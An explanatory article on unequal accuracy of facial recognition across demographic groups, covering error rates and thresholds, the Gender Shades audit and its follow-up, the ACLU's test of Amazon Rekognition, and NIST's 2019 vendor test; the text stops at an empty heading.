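# Unequal accuracy of facial recognition across demographic groups

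## How a face recognition system decides, and the two ways it errs

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces to work out who somebody is, or whether they are who they claim to be. Phones use it in place of a passcode, and airports use it at passport gates. Police use it to identify faces from crime scenes, and some shops and casinos use it to spot people they have banned. The software can mistake two strangers for the same person, or fail to match two photos of one person. Both errors happen more often to some groups than to others, and the differences between groups are larger for the first error.

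Such a gap is called a *demographic differential* when the groups differ in sex, age, race, skin tone or place of birth. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests the algorithms companies send it. In its slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, NIST says the term is more precise than "bias", which already means different things in statistics, sociology and electrical engineering.

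### From two photos to one number

An automated passport gate compares the photo in a traveller's passport with one its camera has just taken. A detector first finds the face in each photo and aligns both faces to roughly the same position. A neural network then converts each face into a list of numbers, the *template*, which represents the person's identity. A third component compares the two templates and produces a *similarity score*, a single number that is higher the more alike they are. If the score reaches a minimum value, the *threshold*, the gate treats the two photos as the same person and opens.

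A problem at an early step carries through to the later ones. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's first full study of demographic differentials, gives the example of a camera whose field of view is too narrow and cuts off the top of a tall person's head. The system might then reject that person at almost any stage, and its owner would have to work out where the fault began.

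*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the simplest way to train the network. The developer shows it pairs of images and adjusts its parameters (tens of millions of numbers in most publicly available systems) to raise the score when both images show the same person and lower it when they show different people. After enough training, the network can produce usable templates for people who were not in the training images, as is the case for nearly all the people it will be used on. Customers do not usually retrain the network on their own photos, so if it performs poorly for some group when delivered, it will continue to do so.

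Each developer picks its own scale for similarity scores. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides, gives an example using two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from the company Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million comparisons of strangers would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the pair at 0.562, higher than Paravision's score, but missed the match. A similarity score is therefore not the probability that two photos show the same person, even when it lies between 0 and 1.

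Face recognition differs from *gender classification*, in which software guesses from one photo whether a face is male or female. A classifier has those categories built in, but a recognition algorithm has no built-in information about any particular person. It compares two faces, so the age, sex and race of the person in each photo can affect the result. Grother and colleagues complained that many people cited two studies of gender classifiers as proof that face *recognition* was inaccurate, though neither study had tested it. They did take the studies as a warning that group membership can greatly affect the results of software that processes faces.

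### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a tester has ten pairs of photos that each show one person twice, and ten pairs that each show two different people. Testers call these *genuine* and *impostor* pairs, though nobody in an impostor pair need be pretending anything. The algorithm gives these invented scores:

- Genuine pairs: 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45
- Impostor pairs: 0.62, 0.51, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.30, 0.25, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10

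The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that the system wrongly declares a match. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it wrongly declares different people. For a threshold T:

FMR(T) = impostor scores at or above T ÷ all impostor scores

FNMR(T) = genuine scores below T ÷ all genuine scores

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
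| 0.60 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some pairs of strangers score higher than some pairs of photos of the same person. For example, one pair of strangers scored 0.62, while two photos of the same person scored 0.58. A better algorithm or better photos can reduce this overlap. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, and therefore the balance between the two errors.

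Real systems are designed for false match rates far below those in the table, usually between one in a hundred and one in a million. Apple claims about one in a million for Face ID, its phone unlock. By a common rule of thumb, the smallest rate a test can support is about three divided by the number of comparisons, so a claim of one in a million needs at least three million impostor pairs. The result also depends on which strangers the tester pairs up. An elderly man and a young woman are easy to tell apart, so a test full of such pairs makes an algorithm look safer than it is. NIST therefore pairs people of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity.

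A public argument over Amazon's Rekognition software was largely about the threshold. According to FAS, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared members of Congress with a set of mugshots and got 28 false matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the default setting of 80%, which suits finding celebrities on social media, when the company's documentation recommended 99% for uses like policing. It added that a mugshot set with many people of colour in it would produce more false matches for members of colour. The ACLU replied that a product with a dangerous default and little guidance is itself a hazard. Both sides have a point, since the 28 matches came from one algorithm at one setting with one set of photos, but careless customers will use the default.

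### One threshold, two groups

The example can be extended to a second group of people, whose ten impostor pairs score 0.72, 0.64, 0.61, 0.49, 0.42, 0.37, 0.31, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.14. The algorithm rates these strangers as slightly more alike than those in the first group. With the same threshold of 0.60 for both groups, the first has one false match in ten and the second has three.

Giving the second group a threshold of 0.70 would bring its error rate back to one in ten, but a system usually cannot change its threshold according to who is in the photo, so almost all systems use a single fixed value. Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for overlooking this. These studies report each group's false non-match rate at the same false match rate, which amounts to giving every group its own threshold. Their results therefore hide the gap in false matches that would exist in any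 real installation.

If the threshold were 0.75, neither group in the example would have any false matches, although the difference in their scores would be unchanged. Grother and colleagues therefore distinguish *differential performance*, a difference in the scores, from *differential outcome*, a difference in the errors that result when a threshold is applied. Only differential outcomes affect people. FAS, however, uses "differential performance" as a synonym for bias, by which it means more errors for some groups. A demographic differential, as defined above, is a difference in outcomes.

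A group can also have more of one error and fewer of the other. If its scores run high for both genuine and impostor pairs, it will have more false matches and fewer false non-matches than other groups at the same threshold. A single accuracy figure can hide this difference, so testers need to report both error rates for each group at the threshold in use.

### Searching a database

The passport gate performs *one-to-one verification*, which compares two photos and returns yes or no. A *one-to-many search* compares one photo, the *probe*, with a whole database, the *gallery*, without a claimed identity to check. It returns a *candidate list* of the most similar faces in order of score.

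Searches have two error rates of their own. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return someone at or above the threshold. If a tester runs 1,000 such searches and three return somebody, the FPIR is 0.3%. A search that returns five wrong people still counts once. Every face in the gallery is another chance of a false match, so the rate usually grows with the size of the gallery. The *false negative identification rate* (FNIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them. If 20 of 1,000 such searches miss, the FNIR is 2%. NIST counts a search as a miss whatever the cause, including a crash or a failure to find the face in the photo. It also prefers to report misses rather than hits, because a fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% looks trivial even though twice as many searches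 have failed.

Police often search without a threshold. In this *investigation mode* the system returns a fixed number of faces, however weak the resemblance, and a person looks through them. Grother gives the example of a search that returns eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the same search would return only the first. The slides also sketch an intermediate arrangement, labelled Clearview AI, after a company whose software many US police forces use. In it, a search at a threshold of 45 finds nothing, and the operator can then lower the threshold to 42, which produces two leads.

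In investigation mode the FPIR is always 100%, because every search returns a full list of candidates, even when the person is not in the gallery. Grother and colleagues conclude that differentials in the algorithm's false positives are "immaterial" here, and that the human reviewer's response is what matters. They are right about the rate, which cannot vary between groups if it is 100% for everyone. But the algorithm still determines which strangers the reviewer sees, and a list of close lookalikes is probably harder to reject than a list of people who barely resemble the suspect.

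### Sorting people into groups

To measure a differential, a tester has to assign people to groups, and each way of doing so loses something.

Self-reported race is the most direct label. But Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* that racial categories change over time, differ between countries, and don't necessarily match how faces vary. A Black American and a Kenyan may share a label but have rather different features. In some collections of police photos, someone other than the person pictured filled in the label.

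Immigration photos often have no race label, so NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in. For its 2019 study it chose 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration. The label is still coarse, since Nigeria alone includes Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller peoples. The method also has to exclude countries with a lot of recent migration from other continents, such as the United States, Britain and France, so it leaves out Black people born in Britain and Asian Americans born in the United States. FAS notes that photos from different countries may also differ in camera and lighting, so part of an apparent difference between peoples could come from the photographs.

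Other researchers label people by skin tone, most often with the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists introduced it in 1975 to judge how sensitive white patients were to ultraviolet light before treating them with it. It had four types at first, and two more for darker skin followed in 1988. A patient's type depends on answers to questions about how the skin reacts to sun, or on a doctor's assessment in person. Face researchers have mostly rated people from photos instead, on a six-step scale modelled on the original. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments* (2022) suggests that a rating given in person by a trained practitioner might count as "true" skin tone. Howard and colleagues found evidence against this when they measured the facial skin of 345 volunteers with a calibrated colour meter and asked them the standard medical questions in person. The resulting Fitzpatrick types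 tracked the volunteers' self-reported race more closely than they tracked the measured lightness of their skin.

The Monk scale, a ten-colour palette for rating skin tone, avoids the questions about sunburn but still relies on visual judgement. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) had more than 1,500 people rate faces photographed on three devices. The raters seemed to correct for some of the colour differences between cameras, but their ratings also carried biases related to race. (The team overlaps with the 2021 study's and was proposing its own scale, so it had some stake in the older ones doing badly.) Poor skin tone data can also lead researchers to the wrong cause. In a simulation where skin lightness alone drove the errors, Howard and colleagues found that noisy measurements of lightness could make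 race appear to be the explanation in a statistical model.

### Who bears each error

On a phone, a false non-match is a nuisance to the owner, who has to try again or type the passcode. A false match lets a stranger in. Strangers rarely try, so most owners notice only false non-matches, but if a group has a high false match rate, its members' phones are easier for others in the group to unlock.

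At a border gate, a false non-match delays a legitimate traveller. If one group has a higher false non-match rate, its members will more often have to try again or wait for an officer. A false match admits someone travelling on another person's passport, which mainly harms the state.

With a watchlist, the effects are reversed. A miss helps the person on the list and harms whoever wanted to find them. A false positive can harm a passer-by who is not on the list. They may be removed from a shop, accused or detained. The person whose photo was matched may also suffer if the system records them as having been somewhere they were not. Some false positives do no harm. NIST mentions casinos that use face recognition to pick out big spenders, where a mistaken match might get someone free hospitality. Police and shop watchlists offer no such benefit, and because few of the people who walk past the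 camera are on the list, nearly all of them are exposed to the error.

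## The Gender Shades audit and its repeat a year later

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known test of unequal accuracy, examined three commercial gender classifiers, which label a face as male or female rather than identify the person. Their error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Journalists and campaigners soon cited these numbers in arguments about police use of face recognition, and much of the dispute that followed was about whether results from gender classification were relevant to it.

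Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, was working on an art installation that let people control coloured patterns on a reflective surface by moving their heads. According to MIT News, she began investigating because the commercial program that tracked their faces appeared to be biased. Her co-author, Timnit Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's classifier was one of the three they tested.

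### Test photos mostly of light-skinned people

Researchers measure this kind of software on a *benchmark*, a fixed collection of photos with known answers. The software can fail on most dark-skinned faces and still score well if the benchmark contains few of them. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photos long treated as the standard test for face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% white. The developers of one recognition system reported 97.35% accuracy on it, with no breakdown by race or sex.

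Part of the skew comes from how people assemble these collections. They run a face detector over a large set of photos and keep the faces it finds. If the detector tends to miss some kinds of face, the missed faces never enter the benchmark, and software that is also less accurate on them doesn't get a lower score.

Buolamwini and Gebru examined two collections of face photos. IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, contained 500 public figures. Its compilers had wanted faces from many parts of the world and had avoided using a face detector to choose the photos. Adience, from 2014, contained 2,284 people, of whom 2,194 had photos clear enough to label. One of the two authors assigned each person a skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, judging from a single photo. People of types I to III, whom the authors called lighter-skinned, made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned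 women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people, so a classifier could have got all of them wrong and still reached 95.6% accuracy.

NIST had tested gender classifiers in 2015 and found them 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women than on men. It used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean, so the test provided little information about accuracy on Black women.

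### Six parliaments

Gender Shades needed a better benchmark, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, a wide range of skin tones, and photos that could legally be reused. Parliaments publish portraits of their members, so the researchers chose countries using a ranking of national parliaments by their share of women. Rwanda ranked first in the world. Iceland, Finland and Sweden were also near the top, and Senegal and South Africa were the highest-ranked African countries after Rwanda. The resulting Pilot Parliaments Benchmark contains 1,270 people from these six countries.

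Three annotators, including both authors, labelled the photos, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. Because skin types judged from photographs may be off by a step, the authors merged the six types into two groups, lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI). People on the border between III and IV could still be put in the wrong group, but the authors had chosen countries from opposite ends of the scale partly to keep such cases few. They labelled sex from names, titles such as "Mr", and appearance. The companies' classifiers allowed only "male" or "female", and the companies did not explain in their documentation whether this meant biological sex or gender identity.

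Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. In most photos, the member faced the camera in even light with a neutral expression or a smile, so the authors expected higher error rates on everyday pictures.

In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the photos through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. All three companies sold gender classification as part of a package that developers could build into their own software. Earlier research suggested that recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each did better on local faces, and the researchers included Face++ to see whether the same was true of gender classification. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on existing benchmarks. The table shows the share of each group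 that each service misclassified.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

An error on a darker-skinned woman means the software classified her as a man. Random guessing would make that error half the time, so an error rate of 34.7% is poor for a commercial product.

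### How the average hides the problem

An overall error rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the photos. For Microsoft on the parliament photos:

0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% = 6.3%

IJB-A had 4.4% darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With the same group error rates and those shares, the result would be:

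0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 2.2%

With IJB-A's demographic mix, Microsoft could have advertised 97.8% accuracy for software that misclassified one in five darker-skinned women, and IBM's error rate would have fallen from 12.1% to 5.1%. These figures are only illustrative, because IJB-A's photos are harder and each group's error rate would probably be higher on them. Even on the balanced benchmark, overall accuracy was 88% to 94%, although darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the people, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

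Splitting the results by skin type alone, or by sex alone, is better than using a single average but can still mislead. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but its error rate was 0.7% for darker-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. It was slightly more accurate for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men, so anyone who looked only at skin type would have wrongly concluded that it had a problem with dark skin in general.

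### Was it the photographs?

Skin type and country almost coincide in the benchmark. Only 91 of the 681 lighter-skinned people sat in an African parliament, all in South Africa, and about 19 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in a European one. The European portraits also tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, so a classifier that did worse on lower-quality photos would appear to do worse on dark skin.

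Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone. The portraits of its 437 parliamentarians were the most consistent in the collection, were comparable in resolution to the European ones, and covered the widest range of skin tones. Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, 0.5% of the darker-skinned men and no lighter-skinned people. IBM misclassified 33.1% of the darker-skinned women, 5.7% of the darker-skinned men, 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men and no lighter-skinned women.

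Some of these groups are small. South Africa had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and zero errors in 27 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of cases). That is still less than half of Microsoft's error rate on the darker-skinned women, so differences between the countries' photos cannot explain the whole gap.

"Gender Shades" suggested that dark skin may go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training photos. It did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. For recognition software, FAS reported in 2026 that it was still unclear which aspects of appearance account for the differences between groups.

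IBM was the only company to give a confidence score with each answer. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but fell to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. Those lower scores mattered when IBM published its own results.

### Warning the companies and testing them again

The Gender Shades auditors warned the companies privately before publishing, much as computer security researchers usually do when they find a flaw. On 19 December 2017 they sent Microsoft, IBM and Megvii a version of the paper that named no company. The public release followed on 9 February 2018, with the companies' names, a website and a video. Naming three competitors at once gave each of them a reason not to be the last to fix its product. Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later, and IBM had responded quickly enough for her to present its updated results along with her own.

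IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. On 21 August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto, ran the same parliament photos through the new versions and through classifiers from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies in the original audit.

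| Company | Darker-skinned women misclassified, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women misclassified, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

Microsoft and Face++ had eliminated roughly 90% of their errors on darker-skinned women, and IBM about half. Accuracy did not fall for any group. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, while the rates for lighter-skinned men, which were already very low, fell by at most 0.3 points.

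The companies mostly credited better data. IBM wrote that "AI systems are only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft described changes to its training photos and its testing. Neither published enough detail for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from the photos rather than from other changes to the software. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reported that IBM had since released a database of a million images for studying the diversity of faces. Microsoft declined to comment, and Megvii did not immediately reply. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that IBM had taken the images from Flickr, and that neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a face recognition dataset.

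IBM reported that the new version had an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, using its own replica of the benchmark, while the auditors measured 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors accepted whichever label had the higher score. Both are legitimate measurements, but IBM's method leaves out the hard cases, and in the original audit the low-confidence cases were concentrated among darker-skinned women. A developer who followed IBM's rule would get fewer wrong answers about these women but would more often get no answer.

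The re-test had limits too. It left out any photo in which the software failed to find a face, so if a detector missed more dark-skinned faces, those failures would not appear in the error rates. The auditors had not given the photos to any company, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild the benchmark, and IBM had built a replica. A company could therefore have tuned its classifier to politicians' portraits without improving it as much for everyone else.

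### Amazon and Kairos as a comparison group

There is no 2017 figure for Amazon or Kairos, which the first audit did not name, so their 2018 results can't establish whether companies improve without being named. In August 2018 they made about as many errors on darker-skinned women as the three named companies had made in May 2017. Amazon's error rate may have been 31% all along, or it may have fallen from, say, 45%. If it fell from 45%, Amazon improved by 14 points without being named, not far short of IBM's 17.7.

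Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting its software, Rekognition, to police forces, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades. Kairos's chief executive had written an op-ed about the subject. The company knew about the audit and took it seriously, so it is a poor example of a company that the audit did not reach.

Timing and company size could also explain part of the difference. Companies update their software periodically, so a test on a single day measures some products just before an update and others just after one. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, wrote that the company had made significant improvements in November 2018, three months after the re-test. Kairos was a small private company with far fewer resources than Microsoft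 or IBM. The results of the named and unnamed companies are also not far apart, since IBM's 17.0% is closer to Kairos's 22.5% than to Microsoft's 1.5%.

The comparison therefore adds little to the before-and-after figures. Those figures also have a weakness, since almost any improvement in 2018 would have helped darker-skinned women most, because most of the errors were on them. The more persuasive evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and that all three companies released new versions within about half a year of the private warning. The audit very likely contributed to the improvement, though nobody can say how much would have happened anyway.

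A later test suggests that the improvements were narrow. In October 2019 Raji and colleagues tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks, using 1,600 photos of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. No earlier public audit had covered Clarifai. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst group, in percentage points. An age estimate counted as correct if it was within eight years.

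| Company | Gender | Age | Naming the celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap left in classifying gender, the one task on which auditors had publicly tested them, but they had a large gap in estimating age. Raji and colleagues took this as a sign that companies may fix only what auditors check. The numbers fit that explanation, but there are no earlier figures for age, and all three companies made many more mistakes on age, which is a harder task. Clarifai was also the least accurate of the three at gender overall, at 86%, so its large gap may be due as much to an inferior product as to the lack of an audit. Amazon's place in the table is also ambiguous, because by its own account it had made its main improvements before the re-test named it in January 2019,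 though after another organisation had drawn attention to Rekognition.

### Members of Congress and 25,000 mugshots

That organisation was the ACLU, and its test did involve recognition. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the test, which cost $12.33. The group built a gallery of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it with a photo of every sitting member of the House and Senate.

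The 28 false matches came from 535 searches, a false positive identification rate of about 5%. IFSEC Global counted 11 people of colour among the 28, or 39%, compared with 20% of Congress. Six of the 28 belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, including the civil rights leader John Lewis.

The 39% is the share of false matches who were people of colour (11 of 28). Gizmodo mistakenly gave it as the error rate for non-white members, which would mean that the software falsely matched about 42 of them. Congress had roughly 107 people of colour, so their error rate was about 10%, against 4% for white members, a ratio of about 2.6. If every member had been equally likely to be falsely matched, 11 or more of the 28 would have been people of colour about 1.5% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but its size is very uncertain because the numbers are small.

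Amazon objected mainly to the default threshold of 80%, but its advice to police changed within a day. A spokesperson told Axios' *Why it matters* (2018) that 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. The next day, the company raised the figure to 99% in a blog post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*.

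The Washington County Sheriff's Office told Gizmodo, in a statement repeated by Biometric Update, that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. If it searched in investigation mode, neither the ACLU's 80% threshold nor Amazon's 99% reflects how the office ran its searches.

Amazon's other objection, that the mugshot gallery was skewed, is a sound point about what the test can prove. Snow did not report the racial mix of the 25,000 photos, so his figures cannot separate the effect of the gallery from that of the software. As a rough estimate, if the software confused white people only with white people and people of colour only with people of colour, at the same rate, about 72% of the photos would have to show people of colour for the gallery alone to produce a ratio of 2.6. The true figure would be higher, because the software would not often confuse, say, a Black congressman with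 an Asian suspect.

The point is weaker as a defence of the product, though, because police do search arrest photos. Gizmodo answered that it reads like an argument against any police use of face recognition, since the makeup of any database affects the results. Whether the extra false matches come from the algorithm or the gallery makes no difference to the person wrongly matched, though it matters to an engineer trying to fix the problem.

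### Amazon's answer to the re-test

When the re-test came out in January 2019, Amazon objected that it had measured the wrong thing, used an old version of the software, and not stated its threshold. In the blog post that mentioned the November improvements, Wood also called the paper misleading and wrote that Amazon could not reproduce its results.

The complaint that the audit tested an old version is correct but limited. Raji and Buolamwini tested the product Amazon was selling on 21 August 2018, and later improvements do not change how it performed that day. But because of those improvements, a newspaper reader in January 2019 could have got the wrong idea of the current product.

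Wood repeated the advice that police use a 99% confidence threshold for facial recognition, but the re-test concerned gender classification, where the auditors had accepted the more likely of two labels. They could usefully have reported how often Amazon's software was unsure. But as with IBM, a 99% threshold would have removed uncertain answers from the count without giving those women correct ones.

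Amazon offered two tests of its own. The first, of gender classification, used 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Amazon published no error rates, so readers could not judge how small the differences were or how women in each group compared with men. The second, of recognition, compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million images from a collection called MegaFace and produced no false matches at a threshold of 99%.

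Amazon reported zero false matches, but a high enough threshold produces that result for every group, and Amazon did not report the missed matches. The result also depends on the gallery, MegaFace. Its compilers had used a face detector to select photos from Flickr, a practice that Buolamwini and Gebru had warned could skew a benchmark. If MegaFace contained few dark-skinned people, the African parliamentarians had few chances of a false match. Amazon had itself objected to the ACLU's mugshot gallery on similar grounds, arguing that its makeup led to too many false matches.

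Wood wanted standardised tests instead, such as NIST's, but said that Rekognition ran on a large set of Amazon's own servers and could not be downloaded for testing elsewhere. Outsiders could therefore test it at the time only by buying access, as the ACLU and the auditors had done. Around 45 AI researchers from universities and companies later cited the re-test in an open letter urging Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*.

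### Gender classification as evidence about recognition

Amazon's most serious objection was that the auditors had tested "facial analysis", which estimates general features such as sex or age, while the public was worried about facial recognition. Wood said the two use different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about the newspapers and called analysis and recognition "as different as apple trees and apple sauce".

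NIST, which had no product to defend, also objected to people citing gender classification studies as evidence about recognition. A gender classifier might label a woman as a man in every photo of her, while a recognition system easily told her apart from everyone else using the same photos. A company could also fix its gender classifier completely and still sell recognition software that mistook strangers for each other. The 34.7% error rate for gender classification is therefore not a false match rate and can't be converted into one.

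The publicity was partly to blame for the confusion. Buolamwini and Gebru discussed police face recognition in their introduction, but they presented their results as findings about gender classification and left identification and verification to future work. MIT News, however, wrote in 2018 that the same kinds of bias "probably afflict" the programs' performance on other tasks. The New York Times ran the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy".

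According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini replied to Amazon that every system that analyses faces needs testing for harmful bias, whatever its task, and that even perfectly accurate systems can be used for mass surveillance. Her argument is a good reason to audit gender classifiers, but their errors are still not evidence about recognition. The ACLU's 28 false matches were evidence about recognition, though from a single product at a single setting. In December 2019, NIST published much stronger evidence, a test of 189 recognition algorithms that found large differences between groups in false matches.

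## NIST's 2019 test of 189 algorithms

On 19 December 2019, NIST published a study that ran 189 facial recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The algorithms came from 99 developers, which NIST called a majority of the industry. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and in some cases by more than 100. The rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three.

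### How the vendor test works

The study was part of the Face Recognition Vendor Test, an ongoing programme to which companies and a few universities send their software. NIST tests each algorithm as a black box, feeding in photos and collecting similarity scores without retraining or adjusting the software. The developers never see the photos, so they cannot tune an algorithm to them, as a company could have done with the Gender Shades portraits. NIST also mixes genuine and impostor pairs in random order, so that the order does not reveal which kind a pair is.

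When an algorithm failed to produce a template from a photo, Grother and colleagues gave any comparison involving that photo a score of zero. This counts as a missed match if both photos show the same person.

Developers who take part agree that NIST may publish their results, and NIST identifies them by name. The 2019 study came with 17 annexes containing more than 1,200 pages of charts, usually one chart per algorithm. Grother and colleagues refused to average results across algorithms, and compared doing so to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A customer normally buys one algorithm, and its results may be far from the average.

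Participation is voluntary. Microsoft and Megvii, two of the companies in the gender classification audits, submitted algorithms, but IBM, Amazon and Kairos did not. The study therefore did not cover Amazon's Rekognition, the product at the centre of the ACLU dispute. The algorithms were also prototypes, and a developer's finished product might behave differently.

Since 2017, NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one algorithms accuracy figures for different demographic groups, hoping they would fix the gaps. Grother and colleagues acknowledged that developers had a stronger incentive to reduce their overall rate of missed matches, and planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates.

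### The photographs

The photos came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, in four collections:

- mugshots taken by police in the United States
- photos submitted with applications for immigration benefits
- photos submitted with visa applications
- photos of travellers taken as they entered the United States

The first three collections mostly meet official standards for portraits. The border photos often do not, because officers take them quickly and in poor light. All four collections include age and sex, but only the mugshots have race labels. For the others, NIST used country of birth instead and grouped 24 countries into seven regions: Eastern Europe, Central America, West Africa, East Africa, the Caribbean, South Asia and East Asia. The regions are broad; "South Asia", for example, includes Iran and Iraq.

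NIST measured false matches by comparing 442,019 application photos with 441,517 photos of other people from the same countries. This produced 195 billion impostor pairs for each of 126 one-to-one algorithms, enough for NIST to measure the false match rate separately for narrow groups, such as Polish men over 65.

### One threshold for everybody

For each algorithm, NIST applied the same threshold to every group, as nearly all real systems do. For the application photos, it set the threshold using 93 million pairs of mugshots of different people, choosing the lowest value at which no more than 3 in 100,000 pairs matched. It then measured how often photos of different people in each group matched at that threshold. For a few algorithms, including one from the Chinese company SenseTime, the mugshot threshold did not suit the application photos and almost every group had a high false match rate,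 but the differences between groups were still visible.

The next table gives both error rates for US mugshots at one threshold. The algorithm came from Imperial College London, and Grother and colleagues used it as their main example. Each impostor pair consists of two people of the same sex and race.

| Group | False matches per 100,000 impostor pairs | Genuine pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian women | 50 | 1.70% |
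| American Indian men | 25 | 1.21% |
| Asian women | 4 | 1.43% |
| Asian men | 1.6 | 0.51% |
| Black women | 2.5 | 0.36% |
| Black men | 1 or fewer | 0.21% |
| White women | 1 or fewer | 0.77% |
| White men | 1 or fewer | 0.62% |

Black women had at least 2.5 times as many false matches as white women, but less than half as many missed matches. If a tester had instead given each group its own threshold, to produce exactly 1 false match per 100,000, every value in the middle column would be 1, which would hide the gap. The last column would also overstate Black women's miss rate, because the higher threshold they would need would cause more missed matches than the real system does.

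American Indian women had the highest rate of both errors, so moving the threshold could not bring them level with white men on both.

### False matches

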